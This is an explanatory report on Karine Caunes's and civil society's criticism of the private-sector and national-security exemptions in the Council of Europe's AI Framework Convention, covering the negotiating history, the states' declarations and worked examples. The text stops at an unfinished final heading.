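# Karine Caunes's criticism of the private-sector and national-security exemptions in the Council of Europe's AI Convention

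## Who Karine Caunes is and what she said about the Convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention) is the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council, a Strasbourg-based human-rights organisation of 46 states, adopted it on 17 May 2024. States that join commit to keeping AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from design through to decommissioning. Article 3 limits this commitment by letting each state decide how to deal with AI risks from private companies, not requiring states to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, and excluding national defence. Civil-society groups that followed the negotiations opposed all three limits. Karine Caunes, a scholar of European law, represented one of those groups at the talks.

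Caunes is editor-in-chief of the *European Law Journal* and holds a doctorate from the European University Institute. She took part in the treaty negotiations through the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group that Marc Rotenberg founded. CAIDP's staff biography, *Karine Caunes*, calls her the group's lead negotiator, which can mislead because governments and the European Union negotiated the text while CAIDP attended as an observer. The European Institute of Public Administration's profile, also titled *Karine Caunes*, states more plainly that she represented CAIDP in the negotiations.

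Her other posts are harder to date because the biographies give no dates. CAIDP's news listed her as Global Program Director in the second half of 2023, and by April 2024 she was speaking as Executive Director of CAIDP Europe. A conference profile, CPDP's *Karine Caunes*, lists her as head of Digihumanism, a centre for AI and "digital humanism", and still editor of the journal. The Digihumanism post appears to be the most recent.

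### How the Council of Europe makes a treaty

The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union, though all 27 EU members belong to it. The Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers, makes the Council of Europe's decisions. The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), made up of national parliamentarians, has an advisory role.

A Council of Europe treaty begins when the Committee of Ministers mandates a committee of government representatives to write a draft. The ministers pass the draft to the Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) and, as PACE explained, cannot adopt the treaty until the Assembly has given its opinion. They need not follow that opinion. Adoption settles the wording but does not bind any state. States then sign, which signals that they intend to join, and later ratify, which commits them. According to LexBlog, the Convention takes effect a little over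 three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. In a recent brochure the Council of Europe counted 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union, leaving the Convention four ratifications short of the threshold.

The treaty is also a framework convention, which means it lays down general principles and leaves the detail to national law and later instruments. The preamble of the March 2024 draft, *Projet de convention-cadre sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Council of Europe, 2024), provides for further instruments on specific questions. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic parliamentarian, examined that draft for the Assembly's legal affairs committee. The committee's report, *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024), attributed the draft's "very general and abstract provisions" to the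 need to accommodate states with different legal traditions. Because the duties are so general, the treaty's effect depends a good deal on the clauses that define whom and what they cover.

### From the preparatory committee to Vilnius

Work on the Convention began in 2019, when the Council of Europe set up a preparatory body, the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI). According to a Council of Europe timeline, CAHAI finished in December 2021 with a paper on the possible elements of a treaty, and its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), held its first plenary in Rome in April 2022. The 46 member states took part, along with the European Union and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel.

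The European Commission slowed the early negotiations because it wanted to finish the EU's own AI Act first. In August 2022 it told EU governments to refrain from negotiating further, according to press reports cited in Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. CAIDP and seven other organisations objected in a joint statement that the deployment of AI could not be paused. The early "zero draft", which Statewatch published, applied only to AI systems operated by the public sector, so coverage of private companies was in doubt from the beginning.

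In January 2023 the drafting moved into a closed group of states that might later join the treaty. Statewatch relayed a report by the news site Euractiv, based on anonymous sources, that the United States had asked for this so that countries' positions would not become public. According to Euractiv, nobody took a formal decision, and the Council of Europe's secretariat, under American pressure, wrote the proposal into the minutes as if the committee had agreed to it. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society observers call for an effective Council of Europe Convention* makes clear that observers kept their seats in the plenary, but they lost access to the drafting.

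The Council of Europe has defended the process as open. In a speech on the treaty (*AI Policy Summit 2024*, 2024), its representative cited 68 contributors from civil society, industry, academia and international organisations, and called the process as participatory and inclusive "as possible". That may well be fair to the process as a whole, but it is a weak answer on the exemptions. Ævarsdóttir, who attended several plenaries for the Assembly and was also kept out of the drafting group, reported that the group settled the last compromises, particularly those on scope, at the very end, leaving the plenary "with no time for meaningful analysis and debate". Observers therefore had the least say over scope, which Global Partners Digital (2024), another observer organisation, described as the most contentious issue of the whole negotiation.

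The CAI finished its draft in March 2024 and sent it to the Committee of Ministers on the 15th. The ministers forwarded it to the Assembly five days later, the Assembly voted in April, and the ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May. It opened for signature at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, the date given in the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*. The European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and seven other states signed that day.

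### What Caunes, CAIDP and the coalition each said

The statements against the exemptions are easy to confuse with one another because the same few organisations wrote or signed most of them. Caunes's own words make up a small part of these statements.

Caunes made her clearest statement in April 2024, in response to the Parliamentary Assembly's opinion on the draft Convention. Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour* reported that the Assembly approved the opinion unanimously on 18 April. The Assembly welcomed the draft but regretted that the text did not cover public and private actors equally, and called the separate approach to companies "a significant loophole". In CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, Caunes congratulated the Assembly for "listening to the voice of AI experts and civil society organisations" and called on the Committee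 of Ministers "to adopt the recommendations of the Parliamentary Assembly" before it adopted the treaty in May.

In the quotation, Caunes endorsed a set of recommendations that dealt with companies and national security, but she did not mention either subject herself. The word "loophole" comes from the Assembly, and the unsigned summary around her quotation is CAIDP's.

She had argued at greater length the year before in *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), written with Rotenberg and Merve Hickok, CAIDP's president. They objected to the closed drafting group, which they said the CAI had accepted at the urging of non-member states. They blamed the bad precedent of the 2001 Cybercrime Convention, which governments wrote to help police forces cooperate, and pointed out that the Council of Europe had included civil society when it more recently updated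 its privacy convention. They also blamed the entanglement with the AI Act, which they said had filled the committee with delegates who held economic portfolios and had little to do with human rights.

Near the end of the article, they reported that civil-society organisations wanted the treaty to cover national security and "dual-use" AI, meaning systems with both civilian and military uses. The reasons they gave were drone swarms and facial surveillance that governments introduce on security grounds and then use routinely. This is the closest Caunes comes, under her own name, to arguing against the national-security exemption. The article predates the finished draft by more than a year and does not discuss whether the treaty should bind private companies.

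Caunes does not appear to have published any signed comment on the treaty as adopted; her quoted statement of April 2024 concerns the draft. Her colleagues and allies assessed the final text, but their views cannot be attributed to her. Rotenberg signed the introduction in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025), and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) wrote EDRi's *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (2024), which finds "significant flaws" in the text.

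CAIDP as an organisation said more, and earlier. Its *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) collects documents from the talks, including CAIDP's protest of 17 January 2023 against the closed drafting group and the position civil-society groups took on national security in September 2023. Those groups asked the negotiators either not to mention national security in the treaty or to treat it as a ground for restricting rights, provided that the restriction had a clear basis in law and was necessary and proportionate. ECNL (2023) based the second option on existing practice, since the main United Nations human-rights covenants already treat national security that way.

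When the CAI finished its draft in March 2024, CAIDP was "disappointed" that the text did not fully cover the private sector, where it said the AI systems with the greatest impact were found. It said the security and defence exemptions were "also of concern", but recognised "the significance of the outcome". This was milder than much of what CAIDP's partners were saying, and the order of the criticisms suggests that the private sector was its main concern. The CAIDP Europe website also lists an essay on whether the Council of Europe is "losing its compass". It is listed without an author's name, so it should not be credited to Caunes.

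The harshest language comes from an open letter to the negotiators, for which CAIDP began collecting support in January 2024. According to the DARE network, a human-rights education association that signed it, the letter had four initiators: the Conference of INGOs (the Council of Europe's own assembly of non-governmental organisations), CAIDP, AlgorithmWatch and ECNL. The version of 5 March 2024, ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024), lists about a hundred organisations, including Reporters Without Borders, the European Broadcasting Union and a European federation of military associations and trade unions. The signatories asked the negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence. Otherwise, they warned, a "hollowed-out Convention" would give people "little meaningful protection".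 Rotenberg and Hickok signed as individuals. Caunes's name is not on the list, so these words can be attributed to her only loosely, through her work for CAIDP.

The letter's signatories were responding to a December 2023 draft that still listed competing options on scope, some of which would have let states leave private companies out entirely. The March 2024 draft requires every state to address the risks that private actors create, though it leaves the means open. When the signatories wrote "hollowed-out", they were therefore warning about a version somewhat worse than the one that emerged, at least in its treatment of companies.

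### What the ministers did with the Assembly's advice

Caunes had asked the ministers to adopt the Assembly's recommendations, which treated the exemptions differently. In its draft opinion to the Assembly, Ævarsdóttir's committee proposed rewriting the national-security clause so that a state could restrict the treaty only for activities that were necessary to protect its security or defence and that complied with human-rights law. The committee also proposed deleting the separate clause that removes defence from the treaty.

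The committee proposed no change to Article 3's rule on private companies. Instead, it called on member states to declare, when they ratified, that they would apply the treaty's principles and obligations in full to private actors, and it counted on reporting and peer pressure to persuade the others to do the same over time. Accepting every amendment would have left the private-sector rule unchanged, so Caunes's request to the ministers, read literally, could have changed the treaty on security and defence but not on companies.

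The ministers kept the substance of the security and defence clauses. Article 3 of the March draft has four paragraphs, on public and private actors, national security, research and development, and defence, and the adopted treaty, which the Council of Europe (2024) published as number 225 in its treaty series, has the same four in substance. According to the official announcement of 17 May, which CAIDP reproduced on its page, states need not apply the Convention to activities that protect national security, though these must still respect international law and democratic institutions, and the Convention does not extend to defence. The condition on security activities was already in the March draft, so it was not a concession to the Assembly. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), an analysis of the final text, still describes the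 security clause as a "blanket exemption".

An amendment on prohibited uses of AI also failed. The March draft required states to assess whether they needed a moratorium or a ban on uses incompatible with human rights. The committee wanted to oblige them to create mechanisms for imposing one, but the adopted treaty still requires only the assessment.

The ministers had no power, however, to carry out the recommendation on private companies. The Assembly had addressed it to the member states, and each would decide whether to respond in the declaration it makes on signing or ratifying.

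## How the Convention treats private companies

The Convention places a stricter duty on states for AI in the public sector than for AI in the private sector, which is why a state's declaration on private companies matters. The treaty itself places no obligations on companies and affects them only through national law or policy. In both sectors, it covers only AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so a shop's use of AI to forecast stock would normally fall outside it.

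### From "shall apply" to "address risks"

Under Article 3(1)(a) of the treaty (Council of Europe, *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten*, 2024), each Party "shall apply this Convention" to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. The accompanying explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) defines public authorities as public-law bodies at any level, from municipal to supranational, and private persons exercising official powers. A company that holds a government contract or provides a public service counts as acting on an authority's behalf. The explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation, however, and in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the Lund University legal scholar Stoyanova (2025) sees room for dispute over what "acting on behalf" of the state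 means.

For all other private actors, Article 3(1)(b) requires a Party only to "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose. According to the Council of Europe, this means a government must adopt or maintain measures, not merely acknowledge the risks, but the measures need not be laws and may include "voluntary measures". A voluntary code of conduct for companies could therefore count. A state cannot avoid the duty by entering a reservation when it joins because, as Ævarsdóttir noted, the Convention allows only one reservation, for federal states.

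Each Party must then explain in its private-sector declaration how it will carry out this duty. It can either apply Chapters II to VI to private actors too or take "other appropriate measures". Those chapters contain nearly all the treaty's substance: the general obligations, the principles, the remedies, risk management and the rules on implementation.

Under Article 3, the declaration need only state this choice. A Party need not list its laws, give a timetable or justify its decision. It files the declaration with the Council of Europe's Secretary General when it signs or ratifies, and may amend it at any time. The Council of Europe wrote that the drafters expected Parties that had not chosen full application to develop their approach over time, but nothing in Article 3 stops a Party from scaling back its approach. The only firm limit is that a Party may not use its approach to companies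 to weaken its existing international human-rights obligations.

A declaration does not need anyone's approval. The Secretary General circulates it to the other Parties, who meet as the Conference of the Parties. The Conference can discuss the effects of declarations and make non-binding recommendations. Each Party must also report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about public and private AI. Ævarsdóttir saw this reporting duty as compensation for the unequal treatment of companies, though she would have preferred the Conference to have an explicit power of review under the treaty.

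The states under review would thus be reviewing one another, and the European Union might have 27 votes in the Conference. In its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), the European Commission planned to seek one vote for each EU member state.

Article 26 also requires every Party to have an independent domestic body that oversees compliance. The article is in Chapter VII, so it applies whichever route a Party chooses for companies. But in a state that chose other measures, the body could judge the government only against the general duty to "address risks."

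### One hiring system, three users

Suppose an AI system scores job applicants and recommends whom to interview, and its scores carry enough weight to significantly affect applicants' rights to equal treatment and privacy. The Council of Europe lists staff recruitment among the uses of AI that could harm human rights.

If a ministry uses the system to hire civil servants, the state must apply the whole Convention, whatever it declared about companies. It must take measures against discrimination, protect applicants' data, and ensure suitable transparency and oversight. It must also ensure that the system is documented and that rejected applicants have an effective way to complain and, where appropriate, enough information to contest the decision. Risks must be assessed and monitored, and the system tested before first use where appropriate. If a chatbot conducts part of the interview, the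 state must seek to ensure that applicants know they are not talking to a person.

The ministry might instead pay a recruitment firm to run the system. The state's duties stay the same, and it has to make sure the firm's work meets them, for instance through the contract. But if the firm also uses the system to choose its own sales staff, it is acting for itself, and the state has the same duties as it does for any other private employer.

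How the Convention affects a private employer depends on the state's declaration. A state that chose to apply the Convention fully to private companies must secure the same kinds of protection for the employer's job applicants as for a ministry's, including documentation, a way to complain and risk management. It need not pass an AI law if its existing discrimination, employment and data-protection laws already provide these protections. The employer must then comply with those laws.

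A state that chose other measures would still have to address the risk that the system discriminates. It could publish guidance for employers, support a voluntary auditing scheme or rely on its discrimination law. The Convention's provisions on information and complaints would not apply, so the employer might have no new duties. Applicants would keep their existing rights under national law and other human-rights treaties.

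Stoyanova finds the two routes hard to tell apart, and the hiring example partly supports this. Most provisions in Chapters II to VI require a Party to "adopt or maintain measures", and the Council of Europe accepts that these can include non-binding guidance and industry agreements that support self-regulation. A state that chose full application could therefore regulate private employers quite lightly. The clearest difference is whether a rejected applicant has somewhere to complain about the system, but even here the treaty requires remedies only as far as a state's other international obligations do. The private-sector gap is thus smaller than it first appears, though partly because full application itself requires little.

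### How the two routes came about

States' negotiating positions are confidential, so Stoyanova reconstructed the history from the published drafts. The drafts of June 2022 and February 2023 covered AI activities "regardless of whether" public or private actors carried them out, and defined the roles of AI "provider" and "user", which companies could fill. Statewatch nevertheless described the first draft as limited to the public sector, possibly because some individual provisions were, such as one requiring a legal basis for AI used by the public sector.

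The July 2023 draft dropped the direct coverage of companies. It also dropped rights for people affected by AI, including rights to human review and to see relevant records, which would have helped the rejected job applicant. Stoyanova concludes that the negotiations lowered protection. The drafts support that conclusion, but they cannot show which governments asked for the changes.

Nor did the July draft settle the question, because the Council of Europe published three options for companies in December 2023:

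- Option A applied the treaty to all AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whoever carried them out.
- Option B applied it to public authorities and those acting for them, and obliged Parties to take "appropriate steps" to realise it among private entities.
- Option C had the same broad scope as Option A, but a separate clause obliged Parties only to take steps to address private-sector risks "progressively".

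None of these options let a state ignore companies altogether. According to Ævarsdóttir, the version that negotiators received before the final plenary in March 2024 included clauses that would have let states exclude companies. She had supported Option A but would have accepted one of these opt-outs, which kept full coverage as the default. A state could have excluded companies only under strict conditions and would still have had to act against the risks they created. The closed drafting group instead produced what she called an "à la carte" system.

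Losing the opt-out was important because it would have required a state that joined without making a declaration to apply the whole treaty to companies. Under the adopted text, the whole treaty applies to companies only if the state chooses this.

Euractiv reported during the talks that the United States wanted to leave companies out and that the European Commission resisted. The public documents are consistent with this but do not prove it. Ævarsdóttir wrote only that "some negotiating States" would not accept equal coverage. She also quoted a letter in which civil-society groups suggested to Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, that the United States take an exception for itself and not "ask every other nation at the table to sacrifice safeguards". The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, warned three days before the talks ended that limiting the treaty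 to public authorities would contradict its purpose. The Supervisor had representatives in the EU's delegation, but its statement was not the Commission's negotiating position.

The result looks like a compromise between these positions. Governments that did not want the treaty's detailed rules to apply to their companies could still join, while those that wanted companies covered got a binding duty and regular reports.

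### The case for and against the compromise

The main objection is that companies build and sell most AI, so a treaty that makes their full coverage optional may miss much of the problem. CAIDP and the signatories of the open letter made similar arguments, and PACE gave the same reason for finding a "loophole" and calling for full application. Caunes endorsed that call and PACE's other recommendations.

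In its draft opinion, Ævarsdóttir's committee added that nobody can easily predict what the treaty requires if each Party decides how to treat companies. It also argued that the arrangement is difficult to reconcile with the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, which requires states to protect people from abuses by private actors as well as by officials. The Assembly had already concluded in 2020 that voluntary rules adopted by companies were not enough to regulate AI. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, an observer at the talks, objected that the private-sector approach allowed "non-binding regulation". That reading is fair, because the official explanation of Article 3 expressly accepts voluntary measures.

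Defenders of the compromise can reply that states regulate business in very different ways and that a treaty meant for the whole world has to allow for this. The Council of Europe cited the diversity of legal systems as a reason for flexibility throughout the Convention, and stressed that every Party must address private-sector risks, even though the measures may vary. Despite her criticism, Ævarsdóttir accepted the need for flexibility. The European Commission valued the treaty's reach beyond the EU, where the AI Act does not apply.

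The European Court's case law also supports the defenders' argument. If European states must already protect people from private abuses, they keep that obligation whatever they declare under the Convention. The optional coverage therefore matters most in countries outside the European human-rights system, such as the United States, Canada and Japan, which the flexibility was supposed to attract. All three have signed but not ratified the Convention, so the flexibility has not yet secured a binding commitment from any of them.

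### What signatories have declared

By the end of June 2026, three of the Convention's 21 signatories had made declarations on the private sector, according to the Dutch government's treaty record. Norway and the EU chose to apply the Convention fully to private companies, and Ukraine chose other measures.

Norway made the simplest declaration. When it signed in September 2024, it declared that it "shall apply the principles and obligations" of Chapters II to VI to private actors, without qualification. The Assembly had asked for this, but the declaration will bind Norway only once Norway has ratified the treaty and the treaty has taken effect.

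The EU's declaration has more backing and more conditions. The wording was ready by July 2025 in *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025), from the Council of the European Union, which consists of EU governments' ministers and is separate from the Council of Europe. The ministers approved the treaty on 21 April 2026 in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), and the EU ratified it on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026).

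In the declaration, the EU commits to applying Chapters II to VI to private actors that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them in the EU. It will do so through the AI Act, and adds that other EU law "may also apply". The European Commission proposed that only the EU, and not its member states, should join the treaty. With one declaration, the EU therefore follows the Assembly's non-binding recommendation on behalf of 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 members.

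The declaration probably changes little for companies, however. The Commission proposed to implement the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law, which it said already covered the treaty's obligations "to a large extent". The declaration contains no plan to fill any gaps between the treaty and EU law. It also ties the EU's treaty commitment to a law that the EU can amend. Because the declaration concerns AI sold or used in the EU, it does not clearly reach a European company that builds a system solely for customers elsewhere.

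The AI Act also differs from the Convention in reserving many of its duties for "high-risk" systems, whereas the treaty has no fixed risk categories. Stoyanova points out that a system used in one of the Act's sensitive areas can still avoid that label if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a "narrow procedural task". In recruitment, which is one of these areas, a tool that only sorted applications by file type might qualify for this exception. A system that scored applicants by profiling them would remain high-risk, because the Act denies the exception to systems that profile people. The sorting tool would still have to comply with EU data-protection and discrimination law, so applicants would keep some protection.

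Ukraine's declaration, made when it signed in May 2025, shows how little detail a state can provide. In the text reproduced in the Dutch record of the treaty, Ukraine promises to take "other appropriate measures" consistent with the treaty's object and purpose. The declaration names no law, authority or programme, and mostly repeats the wording of Article 3. Ukraine is a Council of Europe member, so it has also declined the Assembly's recommendation, at least for now. It can amend the declaration later, and if it joins the EU it will have to apply the AI Act anyway.

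The other 18 signatories, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland, the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, had declared nothing by the end of June 2026. States may wait until they ratify, so this silence does not show which route they will take. The declarations so far suggest that the loophole is narrower in Europe than its critics feared, mainly because the EU had already decided to regulate companies. They provide no evidence yet about the non-European states for which the negotiators most needed the compromise.

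## How the Convention exempts national security and defence

Every Party must take some measures on private companies, even if those measures are voluntary. Article 3 lets each Party choose not to apply the Convention to national security, while defence is excluded automatically. The open letter from ECNL, CAIDP and their allies rejected both as "blanket exemptions" despite this difference.

### A permission and an exclusion

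Under Article 3(2), a Party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". A government can still choose to apply it to its intelligence services. The exemption is given on the "understanding" that the activities respect international law, including human-rights obligations, and the country's democratic institutions and processes.

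Under Article 3(4), matters relating to national defence "do not fall within the scope" of the treaty. The exclusion has no conditions, and Parties cannot opt out of it. A government may hold its armed forces to the same standards under its own law, but it could stop doing so without breaching the treaty.

According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the drafters took this wording from the organisation's founding Statute, which excludes national defence from its work. They added that international law still covers military AI. Karolína Babická and Cristina Giacomin of the International Commission of Jurists, writing for Opinio Juris, found this justification unconvincing. They argued that the Statute keeps the Council of Europe out of weapons, alliances and military operations, but that the Council's human-rights rules also apply in wartime. The European Convention on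 Human Rights has an article on suspending some rights in war, which it would not need if it did not apply in wartime.

The exclusion may matter little for autonomous weapons, because in 2023 the Parliamentary Assembly itself said that the right place to regulate them was a different treaty system, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. But "matters relating to national defence" could also cover non-combat uses, such as an army's use of AI to rank recruits. The AI Convention also does not distinguish defence from national security. A government could therefore argue that its military intelligence service falls under Article 3(4), which lacks even the understanding about human rights included in the national-security exemption.

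### Who is exempt, and who decides

The Council of Europe explained that the security exemption applies "regardless of the type of entities" that carry out the activity. A company that analyses data for an intelligence service is therefore exempt along with the service, but a contractor doing other work on behalf of a public authority comes under the whole Convention. The state decides whether to use the exemption, and a company cannot invoke it if the government has chosen to apply the Convention.

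The exemption depends on what a system is used for, so if a system has both security and civilian uses, the Convention still applies to the civilian ones. It also applies to ordinary law enforcement, including work against threats to "public security", provided that national security interests "are not at stake". That condition could matter a great deal, because a terrorism investigation is both a criminal inquiry and a security operation.

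The Convention does not define national security or specify who decides what it includes. Since the text refers to a Party's own interests, each government will make the first judgement for itself, and it need not announce that judgement. A Party must file a declaration about private companies, but Article 3(2) requires none for national security, and the regular reports under Article 24 cover only what a Party does about public and private AI under Article 3(1). The other Parties might therefore never learn that a government had used the exemption. They can recommend an interpretation of "national security", but it would not be binding.

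The three private-sector declarations the Council of Europe had received by October 2026 do not mention national security. A court could still reject a government's claim that security was at stake, but normally in a case brought under another law.

### A ground for restricting rights

The main civil-society argument against the exemption predates the final text. It comes from *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI*, a short position paper that the Conference of INGOs (CINGO) issued in September 2023. CINGO argued that human-rights treaties already deal with national security by treating it as a possible reason for restricting a right and then subjecting the restriction to a test.

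Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, for example, which protects private and family life, a government may interfere with someone's privacy in the interests of national security only if the law provides for it and it is necessary in a democratic society. The European Court of Human Rights usually also asks whether the measure is proportionate to its aim. National authorities have some latitude, known as the "margin of appreciation", in balancing these interests. CINGO cited the Court's 1976 judgment in *Handyside v. United Kingdom* to show that this latitude does not allow blanket exceptions.

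When an intelligence service reads someone's messages, Article 8 requires the government to justify that particular intrusion. Under Article 3(2) of the AI treaty, the government has to show only that the activity relates to national security, which can be true even of a grossly excessive surveillance programme.

CINGO expected governments to reply that the European Convention would apply anyway, as the general law behind the more specialised AI treaty. It pointed out that this would not help in the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel or Mexico, which took part in the talks but are not parties to the European Convention, or in any other non-European country that joined the AI treaty later. CINGO therefore wanted the treaty either not to mention national security, so that each Party's courts would weigh it under the treaties that bind that country, or to mention it only as a ground for restricting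 rights, subject to the tests of legality, necessity and proportionality.

The second fits CINGO's reasoning better, because an express test would have applied the European standard to every Party, whereas silence would have left courts outside Europe with their existing standards. But the AI treaty mostly lists measures governments must take and grants individuals few rights, so it is not obvious what "restricting a right" would mean for, say, the duty to document a system's risks. The negotiators would have needed a clause about restricting duties, which is closer to what the Assembly later proposed.

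The Commissioner for Human Rights, who monitors rights across the member states, took a similar view in a statement that the Council of Europe published on 13 March 2024, a day before the talks ended. The Commissioner wrote that any exemptions from the treaty's scope should be "based on law and necessary and proportionate in a democratic society". This was slightly more accommodating than CINGO's position, because it allowed exemptions that met these conditions.

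### Facial recognition at a protest

Suppose a domestic security service buys a commercial facial-recognition system to compare the faces at a demonstration outside parliament with a list of people it suspects of working for a foreign power. The treaty's separate exemption for research does not apply, because the system is already on sale.

If the police used the same system to look for people wanted for vandalism, the whole Convention would apply. The state would need measures under Article 16 to assess and reduce the risks to privacy and free assembly, and to monitor and document the effects. Where appropriate, it would have to require testing before first use and consider the views of people whose rights the system might affect. It would also have to assess whether such uses called for a ban or moratorium.

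Article 14 would require records of the system and its use. Authorised bodies would have access to these records and, where appropriate, the people affected would too. The records would have to be detailed enough for those people to contest a decision, such as a stop based on a false match. They would also need an effective way to complain, and an independent body would oversee compliance under Article 26.

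The government may skip all of this for its security service. If the vendor's engineers run the cameras for the service, their work is exempt too. The vendor's sales to shopping centres are not exempt, and the state must deal with them under its usual approach to private companies.

Some of these losses are smaller than they look. Article 15 asks states to seek to ensure that people know when they are "interacting with" an AI system, but someone scanned by a camera in a crowd is arguably not interacting with it. Even the police might not have to put up a sign under that provision, though they would still have to provide "adequate" transparency under Article 8. The duty to provide remedies goes no further than a state's other international obligations. Losing the risk assessment and independent oversight is more serious, because they protect people who never find out that a camera has scanned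 them.

The protesters' remaining protections depend on the country. In a Council of Europe member state, the European Convention on Human Rights still protects their rights to private life, expression and assembly. The government needs a legal basis for the scanning and must be able to show it was necessary and proportionate, which could be difficult if the service scanned thousands of people to find two suspects. Protesters have a right to an effective domestic remedy and can then take a case to the European Court of Human Rights. The Council of Europe's updated data-protection convention, Convention 108+, also covers data processing for national security, with exceptions, but only for states that have accepted it.

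In the United States and Japan, the main international protection is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that both have ratified. It protects privacy and peaceful assembly, and allows limits on assembly for national security only if they are lawful and necessary in a democratic society. As written, this test is close to the European one. But the covenant has no court, and the UN committee that monitors it can hear individual complaints only against states that have agreed to this. Neither the United States nor Japan has agreed, so a protester in either country would depend mostly on national law.

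### The Assembly's amendment

The Parliamentary Assembly wanted to cover national security and defence in one clause. Its formal opinion, *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024), proposed that a Party could "restrict the application of the provisions of this Convention" if the AI activities were "necessary to protect its national security or national defence interests". The activities would still have to respect international law and democratic institutions.

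The Convention would have applied to security services and armed forces by default. Governments would have had to show that an activity was necessary for security, not merely related to it. Military AI would have come under the same conditions as other AI.

The Assembly's rapporteur, Ævarsdóttir (2024), wrote in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* that she could have accepted an opt-out for companies but not a full exemption for national security. She argued that the Council of Europe's powers over security are not limited in the way its powers over defence are, and that the European Convention, the UN covenant and Convention 108+ all cover security activities while allowing restrictions. She also objected that governments would not have to report on their use of the exemption.

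Ævarsdóttir based the new wording partly on Option C of the December 2023 draft, so the negotiators had apparently considered a restriction clause only three months before they finished. She made her version looser than Option C by dropping the word "essential" from its reference to essential national security interests.

The amendment required the AI activity to be necessary but did not require that restricting the Convention be necessary, a weakness that CINGO's second alternative and the Commissioner's formula avoided. In the protest example, a government that could justify the scanning might also have claimed the right to skip the risk assessment, without explaining why an assessment would harm security. A court or the Conference of the Parties could have read the clause more strictly, but the wording did not require them to.

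The ministers, whom Caunes had asked to adopt the Assembly's recommendations, left both clauses substantially as they were.

### How well the defence of the exemption holds up

Defenders of the exemption can point out that human-rights law still binds security services. According to the Council of Europe, security activities that interfere with human rights must have a basis in law, respect the essence of those rights and, where the relevant treaties require it, be necessary and proportionate. CINGO wanted nearly the same test. Under Article 21, nothing in the Convention limits rights guaranteed elsewhere, so a government could not rely on Article 3(2) to defend itself before the European Court of Human Rights.

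This is a good answer to the charge that the treaty lets security services do as they please, but a weaker one to the complaint that it adds nothing where security is concerned. The drafters said they intended to help states carry out their existing human-rights obligations as AI raised new problems, not to create new obligations. The exemption removes that help but leaves the existing obligations in place. CINGO started from the same premise as the exemption's defenders but reached the opposite conclusion, that if the Convention creates no new rights, there is little reason to exempt security services from it.

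Existing law also works better in some places than in others. Babická and Giacomin noted in Opinio Juris that the European Court has been inconsistent about how much latitude to give governments in security cases, and that NGOs and UN experts have documented the use of security arguments to avoid human-rights duties over AI. Their article misquotes Article 3(2) as covering "national interests", which would make the exemption far broader than it is, but neither point depends on that error.

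The "understanding" in Article 3(2) does not clearly limit the exemption. If it is a condition, a surveillance programme that violates human rights loses the exemption and the full Convention applies to it, but too late to require an assessment before first use. If it is only a reminder, it adds nothing to the state's existing obligations. Ævarsdóttir thought the reference to human rights did not change the nature of the exemption, and in practice she is probably right, since the treaty gives no outside body the power to enforce it.

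The other argument for the exemption is that states would not have joined without it. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* (2024) describes a familiar trade-off in human-rights treaties, in which stricter terms tend to mean fewer ratifications. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* likewise calls the treaty's exemptions the usual ones "necessary to satisfy multiple nations". Stoyanova recounts that in 2020 the preparatory committee listed states' greater willingness to be bound as an advantage of a framework treaty.

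All this is plausible, but nobody outside the talks can check it, because the governments' positions are confidential. The US pressure that the Global Governance Institute describes concerned private companies. Babická and Giacomin reported that the European Commission lobbied for an explicit exclusion for security and defence, to match the EU's AI Act, so non-European governments were not the only ones who wanted it.

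The United States, Canada and Japan have also long accepted the UN covenant, which handles national security by allowing restrictions on certain rights, so they might have accepted a similar clause in the Convention. But some governments may well have refused a duty to document surveillance tools and open them to independent oversight, because it would require more of a secret service than a general right to privacy does.

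The exemption has so far attracted signatures but little else. In March 2024, the Institute doubted that the US Senate would ratify any major new human-rights treaty, whatever concessions the negotiators made. By October 2026, none of the five signatory states from outside the Council of Europe had ratified the treaty.

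## What the exemptions leave in force

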